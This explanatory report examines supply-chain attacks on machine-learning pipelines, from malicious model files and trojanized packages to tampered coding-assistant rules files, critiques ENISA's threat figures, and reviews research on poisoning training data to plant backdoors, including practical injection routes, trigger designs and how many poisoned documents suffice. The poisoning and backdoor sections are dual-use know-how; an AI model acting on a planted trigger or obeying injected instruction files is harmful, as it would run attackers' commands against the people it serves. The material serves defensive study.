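# Supply-Chain Attacks on Machine-Learning Pipelines: Poisoned Data and Models, Trojanized Packages and Tampered Coding-Assistant Files

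## How a machine-learning pipeline takes in outside material

In a supply-chain attack, an attacker corrupts something that the victim later chooses to use. Software companies have dealt with such attacks on their code libraries for years. Machine-learning systems depend on the same libraries, as well as on text from the web, datasets and trained models published by strangers, and, more recently, the instruction files and add-ons of AI coding tools. ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, covered such attacks in its 2025 threat review.

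A pipeline is the sequence of steps that turns data, code and existing models into a working model. Corrupted material enters a pipeline at handoffs, the points where material passes from one party or stage to the next.

Few organisations can avoid using outside material. A modern model is a neural network, a mesh of simple calculating units joined by connections. The strength of each connection is a number called a weight, and the weights determine what the model does. Training software runs the network on a great many examples and adjusts the weights to reduce its errors. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), developing a leading general-purpose system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of US dollars. So a small number of organisations carry out pretraining, the long first stage in which a model picks up general patterns from an enormous body of data, and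 everyone else starts from the result. Adapting a pretrained model to a particular job with a smaller dataset is called fine-tuning. Much of this material is shared through model hubs, websites where people publish and download models and datasets. The main one, Hugging Face (2026), reported 13 million users, more than two million public models and over 500,000 public datasets for 2025.

### One project and its six handoffs

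Suppose a small company that sells routers wants an AI assistant to answer customers' questions. The company plans to fine-tune an open model, one whose weights anyone can download, and run it on rented servers.

**Collecting data.** The company has too few support emails of its own, so its engineers add a public set of customer-service dialogues and some pages from networking forums. A volunteer compiled the dialogues, and forum members wrote the pages, mostly under pseudonyms. Some public datasets contain only a list of web addresses, and each user downloads the content from them. Whoever owns an address at the time of download controls what the user receives. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) note in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's attack taxonomy, that an attacker may be able to buy some of those domains and replace their content.

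The basic check on a downloaded dataset file uses a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that software computes from the file's contents. Changing one character changes the hash, and nobody can feasibly build a different file with the same hash. If the dataset's publisher lists the hashes, engineers can recompute them from their own copies and compare. They often do not, because their tools do not do it for them. Hugging Face's library for loading datasets, for example, skips the check on downloaded files by default to save time.

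**Choosing a base model.** The company receives a folder with the weights, a vocabulary file, some settings and occasionally program code. It may well get the model from someone other than the laboratory that trained it. Constellation Research, quoting Hugging Face's report on open models, lists 151,448 derivatives of Qwen, a Chinese model family. The third-largest source of base models in that report is Unsloth, a community account that republishes other people's models in converted form. Some are quantized, for instance, which means their numbers are stored less precisely so that the model fits cheaper hardware. Conversion changes the file's contents, so the laboratory's hash no longer matches it, and the company is relying on the converter's honesty and the security of the converter's account.

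Developers seem to check very little when they load a model. Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026), in *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, searched public code on GitHub for the names of 16,977 models that a scanning service had flagged as unsafe. They found 3,757 of the models in 5,040 projects. They then traced how the code in 1,156 program files passed the model's name to a loading function. None of the recurring patterns included a hash comparison or any check of who had made the model. Where the code did test a condition before loading, the test was for practical matters such as whether a copy was already on the disk.

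The study's sample is selective because every project in it uses a flagged model. A company that inspects models before copying them to an internal store would also leave no trace of those checks in its program files. The most-referenced flagged model is a harmless-sounding Hugging Face test file, which developers use mainly in automated tests. Even so, the result is consistent with how the available tools work. Hugging Face advises developers to pin a model to one recorded version of its repository, but nothing requires them to. *Specification and Detection of LLM Code Smells* (2025) treats a missing pin as a coding fault in its own right, because the weights and safety filters behind a model's name can then change without notice.

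**Installing packages.** The engineers write little of the training software themselves. They install packages, which are ready-made bundles of code, from a registry such as PyPI. Each package lists other packages it needs, called dependencies, and the installer fetches those too, along with their own dependencies. In *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems*, Cesarano and Monperrus (2026) examined 48 open-source projects that together cover every stage from data collection to serving. The projects declare 4,664 dependencies directly, and these expand to 11,508 packages. For every line of code that an operator chooses, the installer brings in nearly four more that the operator didn't choose. A single router company would use only a fraction of these packages, but its share of unchosen code is probably no lower.

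Receivers have better tools for checking packages than for checking other outside material. A lockfile records the exact version and hash of each package, and the installer can refuse anything that differs (hash pinning). Audit tools compare the listed packages against published vulnerabilities. Neither helps much if the recorded version was already malicious and nobody has noticed yet.

**Writing code with an assistant.** A coding assistant, an AI tool that writes code and may also run commands, produces most of the project's remaining code. It reads an instruction file in the project folder that came with an outside developer's template. It also installs software. Shan (2026), in *Do AI Coding Assistants Check Before They Install?*, asked assistants to install six research programs. Most copies of these programs carried evidence of origin, such as a signature or a signed record of how the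 software was built. The assistants opened such evidence before installing in 9 of 1,920 trials, and never ran a command to verify it.

The near-zero result is partly due to the experiment's design. A small model on a laptop accounted for 1,200 of the trials and none of the nine. The software also came from a local copy supplied by the user, which gives an assistant less reason for suspicion than a name in a public registry would. But stronger models did no better in a supplementary run. Claude Fable 5 opened nothing in 50 trials, and GPT-5.6 opened nothing in 72. Making the assistant ask for approval before each command did not help either, but a script granted every request, so the experiment does not show what an attentive human would have caught.

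**Building.** An automated build system tests the code, bundles it with everything it needs and publishes the result inside the company. The bundle usually starts from a ready-made base image from a chip or cloud vendor, and no single list covers everything in the bundle. The build system can attach a digital signature by combining the file's hash with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can then confirm that the holder of the secret key signed exactly this file. But Cesarano and Monperrus point out that a compromised build system can put malicious code into a product and still sign it validly. Build systems also keep the passwords for registries and servers. Early in 2026, attackers got into the build process of LiteLLM, a library for calling language models, through a compromised dependency. The release they published stole cloud credentials and access keys from its users.

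**Deploying.** Finally, the rented servers fetch the packaged software and the weights and start answering customers. This handoff is easy to overlook because the company itself is now nominally the maker of what the servers fetch. Some publishers, including NVIDIA, sign their models, but *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) describes the signature check at download as still manual. After launch, if the company saves its customers' conversations and fine-tunes the model on them, anyone who can chat with the assistant can write some of its training data.

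### Malicious code and malicious behaviour

Two quite different things can go wrong with the router company's base model.

In one case, the weights come as a pickle, a Python file format that can run code while it is being loaded, and someone has hidden commands in the file. When an engineer loads it, the commands run with that engineer's permissions and send a copy of the company's cloud passwords outside the company. The model still answers support questions well. In the other case, the file contains only numbers and runs no code, but whoever trained the model gave it a backdoor, hidden behaviour that appears only under a chosen condition. The assistant recommends a fraudulent repair site when a customer mentions a certain router model (the trigger), and is helpful otherwise.

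Defences against malicious code in a model file focus on files and machines. The company can insist on a format that stores only weights, scan for suspicious commands, or load the model on an isolated computer. None of these would catch the backdoored model, because it contains no malicious code. Defences against backdoors, such as filtering the training set or testing the model's answers, check data and outputs and would miss the malicious pickle. *Artificial intelligence and machine learning*, guidance that the cyber agencies of eight countries, including New Zealand's NCSC-NZ, issued together in March 2026, warns that malicious code can run while the model performs as expected. The guidance lists fine-tuning and pruning, which removes part of the network, among the ways to disrupt malware or poisoning inside a model. But an engineer has to load the model first, and by then a malicious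 pickle will already have run its code.

Cesarano and Monperrus distinguish artefacts such as scripts and settings, whose behaviour a person can work out by reading them, from trained artefacts, whose behaviour nobody can infer by inspection. An independent party can sometimes check ordinary software for tampering by rebuilding it from source and comparing hashes. This check does not work for trained models because training does not repeat exactly. Small differences in how processors schedule and round their calculations build up over millions of steps, so even two untampered runs produce different weights, and a mismatch is not evidence of tampering. An attacker inside a training cluster could therefore release a backdoored model with a correct hash and valid paperwork.

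A clean scan of a model file is thus evidence about its code but says very little about the model's behaviour. Vassilev and colleagues likewise hold that scanning manages some supply-chain risks, while poisoned models call for new methods. Scanner results are consistent with this. When Nguyen and colleagues matched 289 flagged models to the ways developers loaded them, 237 carried a risk of running code on loading and 59 a risk of unsafe operations during use. None was flagged for a backdoor, but the backdoor category in that database covers tampering with a model's structure, which a scanner can look for, so the absence of flags offers little reassurance about the weights.

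A few defenses work against both malicious code and poisoned data or models. Hash pinning catches any file swapped after its hash was recorded, whatever the attacker's aim. However, NCSC-NZ notes that hashes and signatures miss changes made before publication. One kind of attack can also lead to the other. Malicious code on a training machine could rewrite the data or the weights, and poisoned training can produce a coding model that suggests insecure code.

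### What attackers control and what they want

Few attackers control a whole pipeline, and few need to. Each of the following footholds would reach the router company.

| What the attacker controls | Handoff where it enters | Harm it mainly carries |
|---|---|---|
| Some web pages, or entries in a public dataset | Collecting data | Learned behaviour |
| A model repository | Choosing a base model | Either |
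| The account of a package's maintainer | Installing packages, building | Code |
| A file in a shared project or template | Writing code with an assistant | Code, through what the assistant writes or runs |

These points of entry differ in how many victims an attacker can reach and how precisely the attacker can choose them. Someone who edits web pages cannot know which companies will train on them. An attacker with access to a package maintainer's account can reach everyone who installs the next release. A tampered project file may reach only one team, but the attacker chooses which one.

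Credentials are an obvious target for attackers, since a cloud password or a registry login is worth money and can be used in further attacks. Some attackers want persistence, which means keeping their access after the victim has removed the first intrusion. A stolen publishing key can provide this, and so, in a sense, can a backdoor that survives fine-tuning by the model's next owner. Others want to alter a model's outputs so that it makes a certain recommendation, gives a wrong answer or writes insecure code. Some want only computing power, as in 2024, when a compromised AI library installed cryptocurrency-mining software on its users' machines. Cisco's (2025) taxonomy of 22 supply-chain threats groups manipulated data and weights separately from unsafe file formats and from compromised packages, which roughly separates attacks that change a model's behaviour from attacks that run malicious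 code.

Supply-chain attacks differ from the better-known prompt injection, in which someone manipulates a finished model through its inputs. For example, a customer might type a message that overrides an assistant's instructions, or plant one on a web page that the assistant later reads. Prompt injection doesn't change the model's weights, and the company can end an attempt by filtering the message or deleting the page. But a backdoor stays in every copy of the weights, and a stolen password works from anywhere until somebody changes it.

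Tampered instruction files fall on both sides of this boundary. The coding assistant is a finished model that reads the file as input, so the attack on the assistant is a prompt injection. For the router company, the file is outside material that came with a template, and whatever the assistant does in response ends up in the product.

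## What ENISA reported and how strong the evidence is

*ENISA Threat Landscape 2025* (Boutemeur, Lella and colleagues, 2025) covers AI in section 4.5. Most of the section is about attackers' use of AI, including phishing emails written by language models, faked voices, and websites that pose as popular AI tools to deliver malware. Two sentences concern the material that goes into AI systems, and they mention three developments. Attackers reportedly spread trojanized packages (software packages with hidden malicious code) through poisoned models on hosting sites and through the PyPI registry. A technique called the Rules File Backdoor puts malicious instructions into files that coding assistants such as Cursor and GitHub Copilot read. A new term, "slopsquatting", had appeared for registering package names that language models invent.

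### What the footnotes support

Only the first of these is an attack that someone has seen in use. ENISA's footnote cites an article by ReversingLabs, a company that sells malware analysis, about fake Alibaba packages on PyPI. The packages hid malicious code inside a model file, and the code ran on the victim's computer. The word "poisoned" could mislead here, because nobody had changed how a model answers questions. For the router company, the equivalent would be the pickle that steals cloud passwords, not the assistant that recommends a fraudulent repair site.

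The Rules File Backdoor is an attack that researchers demonstrated. Pillar Security, which ENISA cites, presented it as a newly found weakness in two products, and ENISA names no victim. But ENISA's sentence about it opens with "Also observed", so a hurried reader could mistake the demonstration for an incident. The evidence for slopsquatting is weaker still, because ENISA reports only that the term exists, citing the security company Socket.

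Section 4.2, on the suppliers and tools that organisations depend on, has firmer cases. Lazarus, a hacking group linked to North Korea, placed malicious packages for npm, the JavaScript registry, in GitHub repositories. The packages imitated genuine libraries and gave the group a way into developers' machines. In late 2024 other attackers hijacked several companies' Chrome extensions, particularly ones related to AI and VPNs. ENISA cites four sources for the extension campaign, including Cyberhaven, which had little reason to exaggerate because its own extension was hijacked.

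An engineer on a machine-learning team could lose a registry password to either campaign, though neither specifically targeted model building. Lazarus's packages could affect any developer who installed them, and an AI-related browser extension is a tool for people who use finished models. ENISA also reports in the same section that the number of passwords and keys found exposed in code repositories rose by 25% between 2023 and 2024. An attacker who finds a publishing key can use it to release packages without having to trick anyone into giving up their credentials.

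Researchers at Westfälische Hochschule, a German university, found many broken links in two ENISA reports from October and November 2025. According to heise online's *EU cyber agency secretly uses AI for reports*, 26 of the 492 footnotes in one of the reports were wrong, and the errors looked as if a language model had made them up. For instance, one link to a Microsoft page contained a name for a Russian hacking group that Microsoft does not use. ENISA admitted "deficiencies" and said it had used AI for minor editorial changes. The Threat Landscape came out that October, and its change log records edits to the references in December 2025 and January 2026. A bad link doesn't make an incident false, but readers can't use it to check the source, which matters in a review based mostly on other people's reports.

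### Where the summary outruns the body

In the executive summary, Boutemeur and colleagues list "model poisoning techniques" among the methods that make adversaries more effective, alongside synthetic media and jailbroken models, whose safety limits someone has bypassed. Section 4.5 supports a much narrower claim. It describes the malicious model files and criminals who use retrained language models such as WormGPT for fraud, but retraining a model for one's own use does not poison anyone else's. It reports no case of an attacker altering a model's weights to make another organisation's system misbehave.

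The same sentence of the summary overstates a second finding. It says that AI-supported phishing accounts for more than 80% of observed social engineering (attacks that work by deceiving people) worldwide. In the body of the report, the figure is for phishing emails identified between September 2024 and February 2025, over 80% of which used AI "to some extent". It comes from KnowBe4, a company that sells anti-phishing training.

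ENISA's press release, *EU consistently targeted by diverse yet convergent threat groups*, goes further and says without qualification that attacks on the AI supply chain "are on the rise". Section 4.5 of the report gives three examples, two of which are not incidents, and no count for any earlier year. Attacks may be increasing, but these examples can't establish that.

A more cautious judgment in section 4.5 is a better guide. ENISA writes there that, on public evidence, people misuse AI tools more often than they try to compromise AI systems. It adds that researchers have found several ways an attacker could subvert a model's intended function, and it calls these proofs of concept. The footnote on that sentence cites a paper from June 2024, the month before ENISA's reporting period began. So the comparison seems to rest on earlier research at least as much as on the incidents ENISA collected.

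### What the percentages count

The review covers 4,875 incidents from 1 July 2024 to 30 June 2025. ENISA's analysts took most of them from published material and added anonymised information from EU member states and partner organisations. They warn that this gives an incomplete picture. Sector information was missing or too vague to use for 28.5% of the incidents. They also caution that more reporting about a threat may reflect the audience's interest rather than more frequent attacks. This caution is relevant to reporting about AI.

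The two figures in the review that look like measurements of supply-chain attacks do not measure attacks on AI pipelines. They are the 10.6% share of supply-chain risks among "threat categories" and the 8% share of malicious applications among intrusion vectors, the routes by which attackers first get in.

The 10.6% comes from a breakdown in which mobile threats make up 42.4%, web threats 27.3%, and threats to operational technology, the computers that run industrial equipment, 18.2%. These are very unlikely to be shares of all 4,875 incidents, because distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attacks, which flood a website with traffic until it fails, account for 76.7% of those incidents and no category in the breakdown is that large. The review's text gives no total for the breakdown, but the smallest number of cases that produces all four percentages is 66, of which seven would be supply-chain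 cases. The real total may be larger, but the 10.6% is unlikely to represent hundreds of supply-chain cases.

It is also unclear which attacks belong in the category. ENISA's glossary defines a supply-chain attack as one that exploits vulnerabilities in suppliers or service providers to reach organisations downstream. A March 2025 breach described in the review easily fits this definition. Attackers stole data from a company that runs a platform for several Italian transport firms, and one firm's ticketing systems were down for two days. But a stranger who uploads a counterfeit package, or edits a web page that will end up in a training set, has not exploited a vulnerability in any supplier.

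The 8% figure is lower than those for phishing (about 60%), software vulnerabilities (21.3%) and botnets, or networks of hijacked computers (9.9%). Boutemeur and colleagues take it as a sign that compromised or trojanized software still plays a part in intrusions. The 8% could include malicious PyPI packages, but it could presumably also include fake banking apps on phones, and ENISA does not separate them. Data poisoning fits none of the listed categories. The attacker does not have to break in, because the victim collects the corrupted data and trains on it.

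### The 2026 edition

ENISA (2026) published the next edition in September 2026 and switched to the calendar year, so this edition covers January to December 2025. It is again based mainly on open sources. *Europe’s technology backbone is becoming a cyber target* (Pogorelec, 2026) puts the new total at 8,257 incidents, 69% more than in the previous edition.

| | 2025 edition | 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|
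| Period | July 2024 to June 2025 | January to December 2025 |
| Incidents | 4,875 | 8,257 |
| DDoS attacks | 76.7% (about 3,740) | 51.3% (about 4,240) |
| Break-ins | 17.8%, as "intrusions" (about 870) | 39.5%, as "unauthorised access" (about 3,260) |

The increase is not a trend. Both editions cover the first half of 2025, so they share six months. The break-ins show how misleading a comparison would be. If the two editions counted the same thing, the second half of 2025 would have produced at least 2,390 break-ins, nearly three times as many as the whole of the preceding twelve months. Late reports of older incidents may explain some of the gap. A change in what ENISA collects, or in what it calls a break-in, probably explains more. The agency also states that it used AI in a limited way to help collect and process the new data, which may have brought in more cases. (It adds that the text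 contains no AI-generated content and that all references worked at the time of publication.)

The new edition continues the supply-chain themes of section 4.2. ENISA writes in the executive summary that attacks on suppliers, cloud services and other dependencies kept causing large incidents. Pogorelec reports that the cases involved compromised software, code repositories, browser extensions and widely used packages, much the same list as a year earlier. The example with the clearest damage is a conventional ransomware attack on an IT company in Sweden, which disrupted personnel reporting systems and affected some 200 local and regional governments.

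In 2026, ENISA's statements about AI focused on its use by attackers. The executive summary describes criminals, state-linked groups and propagandists building AI into their operations. One highlight of ENISA's press release, *Exploring the evolution of the cyber threat landscape*, is that the agency expects attackers to make more use of emerging AI models. The Euronews headline in November, *AI is industrialising cyberattacks, says EU cybersecurity agency* (2026), had the same emphasis. None of these statements quantifies attacks against AI pipelines, so they do not support ENISA's 2025 claim of a rise.

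### Under-reporting and exaggeration

Public incident collections probably miss many of these attacks. ENISA's analysts note that ransomware and DDoS attacks come to light quickly, often because the attackers announce them, while reports on espionage campaigns appear six months to more than four years later. Poisoned training data should be harder to notice than either, because the attacker benefits from keeping quiet and the victim sees only a model that is sometimes wrong, as models ordinarily are. Even if such cases were common, few would appear in a one-year collection of mostly published reports.

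The argument is weaker for malicious packages, though security companies make it forcefully. Phoenix Security's *The Acceleration* counts 59 campaigns and 657 malicious packages between June 2024 and June 2026. None of the campaigns received a CVE number, an entry in the standard public catalogue of software flaws, while it was active. Phoenix Security concludes that scanners relying on this catalogue could not detect any of them. That is a useful warning to anyone whose only defence is such a scanner, but the catalogue records software flaws, and a package written to steal passwords has no flaw in that sense. The missing numbers don't mean that the campaigns went unreported, since Phoenix Security was able to list them. PyPI, the registry that matters most to machine-learning teams, accounts for only 9% of the entries, against 79.3% for npm.

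Security companies, on the other hand, may inflate the danger. All three of ENISA's AI supply-chain examples trace back to companies that sell protection against such attacks. These companies choose what to look for, and a memorable name helps publicize a finding. ReversingLabs' *RL SSCS Report 2026* (2026), a summary of the company's own annual study, cites a malicious campaign on Hugging Face called nullifAI and a self-spreading worm called Shai-hulud as proof that supply-chain threats "came to the fore in 2025". The summary also praises the company's analysis product. Listing the two campaigns together makes them sound comparable, but the summary gives no figure for how many people each one harmed. ENISA's use of such material can then make it seem official. Infosecurity Magazine's *Phishing Dominates EU-Wide Intrusions, says ENISA* remarked on the lack of statistics when it reported the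 agency's warning about growing attacks on "critical dependency points".

A company's commercial motive is a better reason to doubt its claims about how common an attack is than its claims that the attack exists. When a company names a malicious package, other researchers can examine the same file if someone kept a copy after the registry removed it. They have no comparable way to check a claim that a type of attack is growing, because the figure depends on how hard the company looked and what it chose to count.

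Incident responders have less commercial interest in the threats they report. CERT-EU, which handles cyberattacks on the EU's own institutions, dealt with nine significant incidents in 2025, down from 15 the year before. Attackers got in through software vulnerabilities in seven of the nine, according to CERT-EU's *Threat Landscape Report 2025*. These figures are only partly reassuring, because nine cases are too few to reveal a rare kind of attack, EU institutions probably train few models, and responders investigate what somebody has already noticed. The caseload suggests that an ordinary public body should patch its internet-facing systems before it worries about backdoored models. But it is almost no help in estimating how often anyone poisons training data, and controlled experiments are, for now, more informative on that question than incident counts.

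## How training data is poisoned and how much poison is needed

To poison a model's training data, an attacker first has to get something into it. Most early research assumed that the attacker could already change part of the dataset. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) describes two ways an outsider could do this.

### Getting into the dataset

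An attacker can poison a dataset by buying expired domains that it still links to. Image datasets such as LAION-400M are lists of web addresses with captions, so the new owner of a domain decides which pictures later users download from it. In 2023, an attacker could control at least 0.01% of LAION-400M for $60 a year.

The researchers bought six expired domains for each of ten datasets and logged the requests. Over six months, they counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. They served error messages instead of images, so no one was harmed. In a separate offline test, they replaced 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of LAION-400M, and trained a model on the altered dataset. The attack made the model misclassify a chosen image 60% of the time.

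The other way is to edit a website just before someone copies it. Wikipedia publishes regular snapshots of its articles, which model developers use as training data. Volunteers usually undo vandalism quickly, but a snapshot keeps any that is present when an article is copied. Carlini and colleagues could predict when most articles would be copied to within about half an hour, while roughly a third of reversals took more than an hour. They estimated that an attacker could get malicious edits into 6.5% of the English Wikipedia. They consider this estimate cautious because it allows only one attempt per article, but editing limits or blocked accounts could lower it.

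Both routes are more limited today. After the warning, six of the datasets began to include hashes of their images, and the most popular download tool gained an option to check them. This option rejects swapped images, but it also rejects many harmless ones, because websites resize and re-encode their images. In one older dataset of 3.3 million images, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched the originals. Three datasets that appeared after the warning had no hashes. Researchers at Wikipedia's parent organisation acknowledged the weakness. Wikipedia is also a small part of a modern training set, accounting for 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, a recent open collection.

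Most of the rest comes from ordinary web pages, and many of those let strangers write on them. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) estimated how often a planted comment would end up in training data. They found comment sections on 3.4% of the pages they studied from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web that most open training sets draw on. When software reduced those pages to plain text, 71.9% of the planted comments survived, and 5.5% of the surviving pages then passed the quality filters. Multiplying the three figures gives the share of all pages where a planted comment would reach the training data, about 0.13%.

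At that rate, an attacker who wanted 250 poisoned documents in the final dataset would have to try about 190,000 pages. Graf and colleagues give a range of 100,000 to one million, which is feasible with automated commenting. Most of those attempts would fail only because the page has no comment section, so an attacker who skipped such pages would need to post roughly 6,300 comments that stay up. However, the researchers planted their comments in stored copies of pages, so their figures do not account for spam filters and moderators. They also tested online advertisements and found that these do not work, because the crawler's saved copy of a page does not include the advertisement's text.

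### What counts as a successful attack

Call the clean training data *D* and the attacker's additions *P*. The developer unknowingly trains a model *M* on both. Let *x* be an ordinary input and *t(x)* the same input with the trigger added. A backdoor attack succeeds if two things are true:

- Given *t(x)*, *M* does what the attacker wants, at least most of the time.
- Given *x*, *M* behaves like a model trained on *D* alone.

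A backdoored model produces the attacker's chosen behaviour when an input contains the trigger and behaves normally otherwise. The normal behaviour keeps the backdoor hidden, since a developer's tests are unlikely to contain the trigger. The attack success rate is the proportion of triggered inputs that produce the attacker's behaviour. Some attackers use no trigger. They may want a model to favour a certain brand in every conversation, or to be worse at everything.

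One can measure the amount of poison by the number of documents in *P* or by their share of the whole, |*P*| / (|*D*| + |*P*|). The two measures are equivalent for a single training run, but the difference matters for larger models, which developers train on more text. If an attack needs a certain share, a larger training set offers some protection because the attacker has to supply more poison. It offers none if the attack needs a certain number of documents, and it gives the attacker more places to hide them.

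### The 250-document study

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested whether an attack's success depends on the number of poisoned documents or on their share of the training data. The researchers, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, trained 72 language models from scratch in four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion weights. They used about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) of training text per weight, a common rule for using computing power efficiently, so the largest models were trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the two smaller sizes, they also tried half and double the usual amount of text. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the training data and ran each combination three times.

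Each poisoned document started with a snippet of normal text, followed by a made-up keyword that served as the trigger and then a long run of random tokens. A model that learned the pattern would produce gibberish whenever the keyword appeared in its input. This behaviour is not very harmful, but researchers can measure it during pretraining, whereas they can test many worse behaviours only after fine-tuning.

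To measure the attack's effect, the researchers had each model continue 300 passages with and without the keyword, then compared the perplexity of the continuations, a measure of how unpredictable a text is. An increase of 50 meant visibly garbled text. With 250 poisoned documents, the keyword raised perplexity by over 200 at every model size by the end of training, but with 100 documents the attack failed at every size.

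The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens in total. The table gives their share of the training data for each model size. The last column shows how many documents an attacker would have needed if poisoning had required the same share as in the smallest model.

| Model size (weights) | Training tokens | Share of 250 poisoned documents | Documents needed for a fixed share of 0.0035% |
|---|---|---|---|
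| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 250 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.00105% | about 830 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | about 2,900 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | about 5,400 |

Earlier experiments typically let the attacker control 0.1% of the training data. For the 13-billion-parameter model, that would be 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of this kind.

Diluting the poison with more clean text seems to have had little effect in itself. The 600-million-parameter model needed about the same number of poisoned documents whether it trained on half or double the usual amount of text. This makes it less likely that dilution hinders the poisoning of larger models but is offset by their ability to learn from fewer examples.

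Souly and colleagues saw the same pattern with a second behaviour, switching from English to German after a trigger. They continued training a half-trained model with 6.9 billion weights, varying the poisoned share of the data from 0.1% to 5%. The success rate still depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen.

Both behaviours are simple, though, and Anthropic's own summary of the study leaves open whether the pattern holds for larger models or for more harmful behaviour, such as writing insecure code. Anthropic also argues that the result is of limited use to attackers, whose main difficulty is getting any chosen page into a training set at all. An attacker who could guarantee the inclusion of one page could just make that page longer. The comment-section estimates suggest that getting a page included is difficult, but not prohibitively so.

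### Harder behaviours and later training

After pretraining a model, developers train it further before selling it so that it answers questions, refuses dangerous requests and uses tools. A backdoor planted during pretraining is of little use to an attacker if this later training erases it.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested this with a much more dangerous behaviour. They tried to plant a backdoor in an agent, a model that carries out tasks by running commands on a computer, so that it would download and run a script of the attacker's choice when the trigger appeared in its input. They pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% was poison. They then used only clean data to turn each model into an agent in three stages. They trained it first to imitate good answers, then on comparisons between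 better and worse answers, and finally on tasks for which software rewarded success.

The backdoor survived all three stages. In the most effective version, the trigger was any file path containing a certain company's name, which could easily come up in a victim's normal work. Given 32 attempts at each test request, the 4-billion-parameter model issued the malicious command at least once for 92.7% of requests, the 1.7-billion-parameter model for 51.9% and the smallest for 13.1%. The success rate on a single attempt would be lower, but an attacker with many potential victims gets many attempts. None of the agents issued the command on ordinary command-line tasks without the trigger.

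The success rate depended heavily on the kind of trigger. When the trigger was a rare string of symbols, which the attacker would have to place where the agent would read it, the attack on the 4-billion-parameter model succeeded only 10.5% of the time.

These attacks also used far more than 250 documents, since 0.1% of the training data amounted to half a million. When Hu and colleagues cut the number to 2,500, the 4-billion-parameter agent issued the command for 1.4% of test requests. Those documents contained about 500,000 tokens, slightly more than the amount that reliably produced gibberish in the 250-document study. So 250 is not a general threshold, and more complicated behaviour may well need more poison. However, the 1.4% comes from a single training run with the weaker trigger, and the researchers did not test the file-path trigger with so few poisoned documents.

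Other effects fade after fine-tuning on clean data. Graf and colleagues trained models on planted questions and answers that promoted one company over a competitor, such as Citroën over Renault. When 0.1% of the training data was poisoned, their largest model, with 1.3 billion weights, favoured the promoted company in 71.5% of comparisons, against 52.5% for a clean model. Clean fine-tuning shrank this gap from 19 percentage points to 2.6, but in their smallest model the gap only fell from 18.6 points to 7.4.

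Larger agents thus kept more of the backdoor, whereas larger models in the brand experiment lost more of the bias. The trigger may explain the difference. A general preference for Citroën affects how a model answers ordinary questions, so ordinary fine-tuning can change it. A backdoor stays inactive while the model trains on clean examples, so this training may do little to weaken the link between trigger and command. Neither study tested this explanation, and the studies differ in many other ways.

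Further training can also weaken a backdoor. Souly and colleagues found that more pretraining on clean text slowly weakened one that made their model switch to German. Training against the behaviour itself worked much better. When they taught the poisoned model to answer in English even when the question was in German, the backdoor's success rate fell close to zero. However, a real developer would rarely know which behaviour to train against.

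Neither of the 2026 studies pretrained a model larger than those in the 250-document study. It is therefore still unknown whether a few hundred or a few thousand documents could plant a lasting backdoor in a leading commercial model.

### Fine-tuning and preference data

Fine-tuning datasets are much smaller than pretraining datasets, often a few thousand examples, so each poisoned example is a larger share of the total. Souly and colleagues found that the number of poisoned examples still mattered more than their share. They used OpenAI's public fine-tuning service to teach GPT-3.5 Turbo to answer in German after a trigger, mixing poisoned examples into datasets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 examples. The attack's success rate passed 80% with between 50 and 90 poisoned examples at all three sizes. Ninety examples are 9% of the smallest dataset and 0.09% of the largest.

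They got similar results when they taught Llama 3.1, an open model with 8 billion weights, to comply with harmful requests that it would otherwise refuse. The exact number of poisoned examples needed depends on the training settings. For the smallest GPT-3.5 dataset, it ranged from 20 to 90 as the learning rate varied, which sets how strongly each example changes the weights.

*Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* covers 24 models with 1.5 to 72 billion weights and reports that the larger ones were significantly more susceptible to poisoning, learning harmful behaviour from very little exposure to poisoned data.

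*Phantom Transfer and the Basic Science of Data Poisoning* concludes that an attack's success depends on the share of poisoned examples in the training data, not their number. Its attack makes a model speak more warmly of Catholicism when a user mentions Ronald Reagan. The attack worked just as well with 2,000 poisoned and 3,000 clean examples as with 4,000 and 6,000, a poisoned share of 40% in both cases. However, both poisoned sets are far larger than the 50 to 90 examples in the GPT-3.5 experiment, and the effect may already have levelled off at 2,000.

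A few dozen bad examples could easily reach the router company through the public set of customer-service dialogues, because the volunteer who compiled it controls both the customers' questions and the answers. A customer would have more difficulty poisoning the company's saved chats, because the poisoned examples in these experiments included the answer, and a customer writes only one side of the conversation. Larger developers often buy fine-tuning data from contractors. An attacker might get a job with one of these contractors, but researchers have done little to study how feasible this is.

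Many developers also use preference data. People compare two answers to the same question, and their choices train a second model, called a reward model, to score answers. The language model then learns to produce answers that score well. An attacker who labels some of the comparisons can reward harmful answers to questions that contain a trigger.

Poisoning preference data appears to take more poison. Javier Rando and Florian Tramèr found in 2023 that they could not create a backdoor for harmful requests in general by poisoning less than about 5% of the preference data, according to the review of earlier work in *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026). In a set of 100,000 comparisons, that would be 5,000. One likely reason is that the poison has to corrupt the reward model before it can affect the language model. Studies of this kind usually report only the poisoned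 share and do not vary the amount of clean data, so it is unclear whether a larger preference dataset would offer more protection.

### When clean data makes the poison stronger

Clarke and colleagues found cases in which a poisoned dataset had almost no effect until they added clean data to it. Everything above assumes instead that clean data either weakens the poison or makes no difference.

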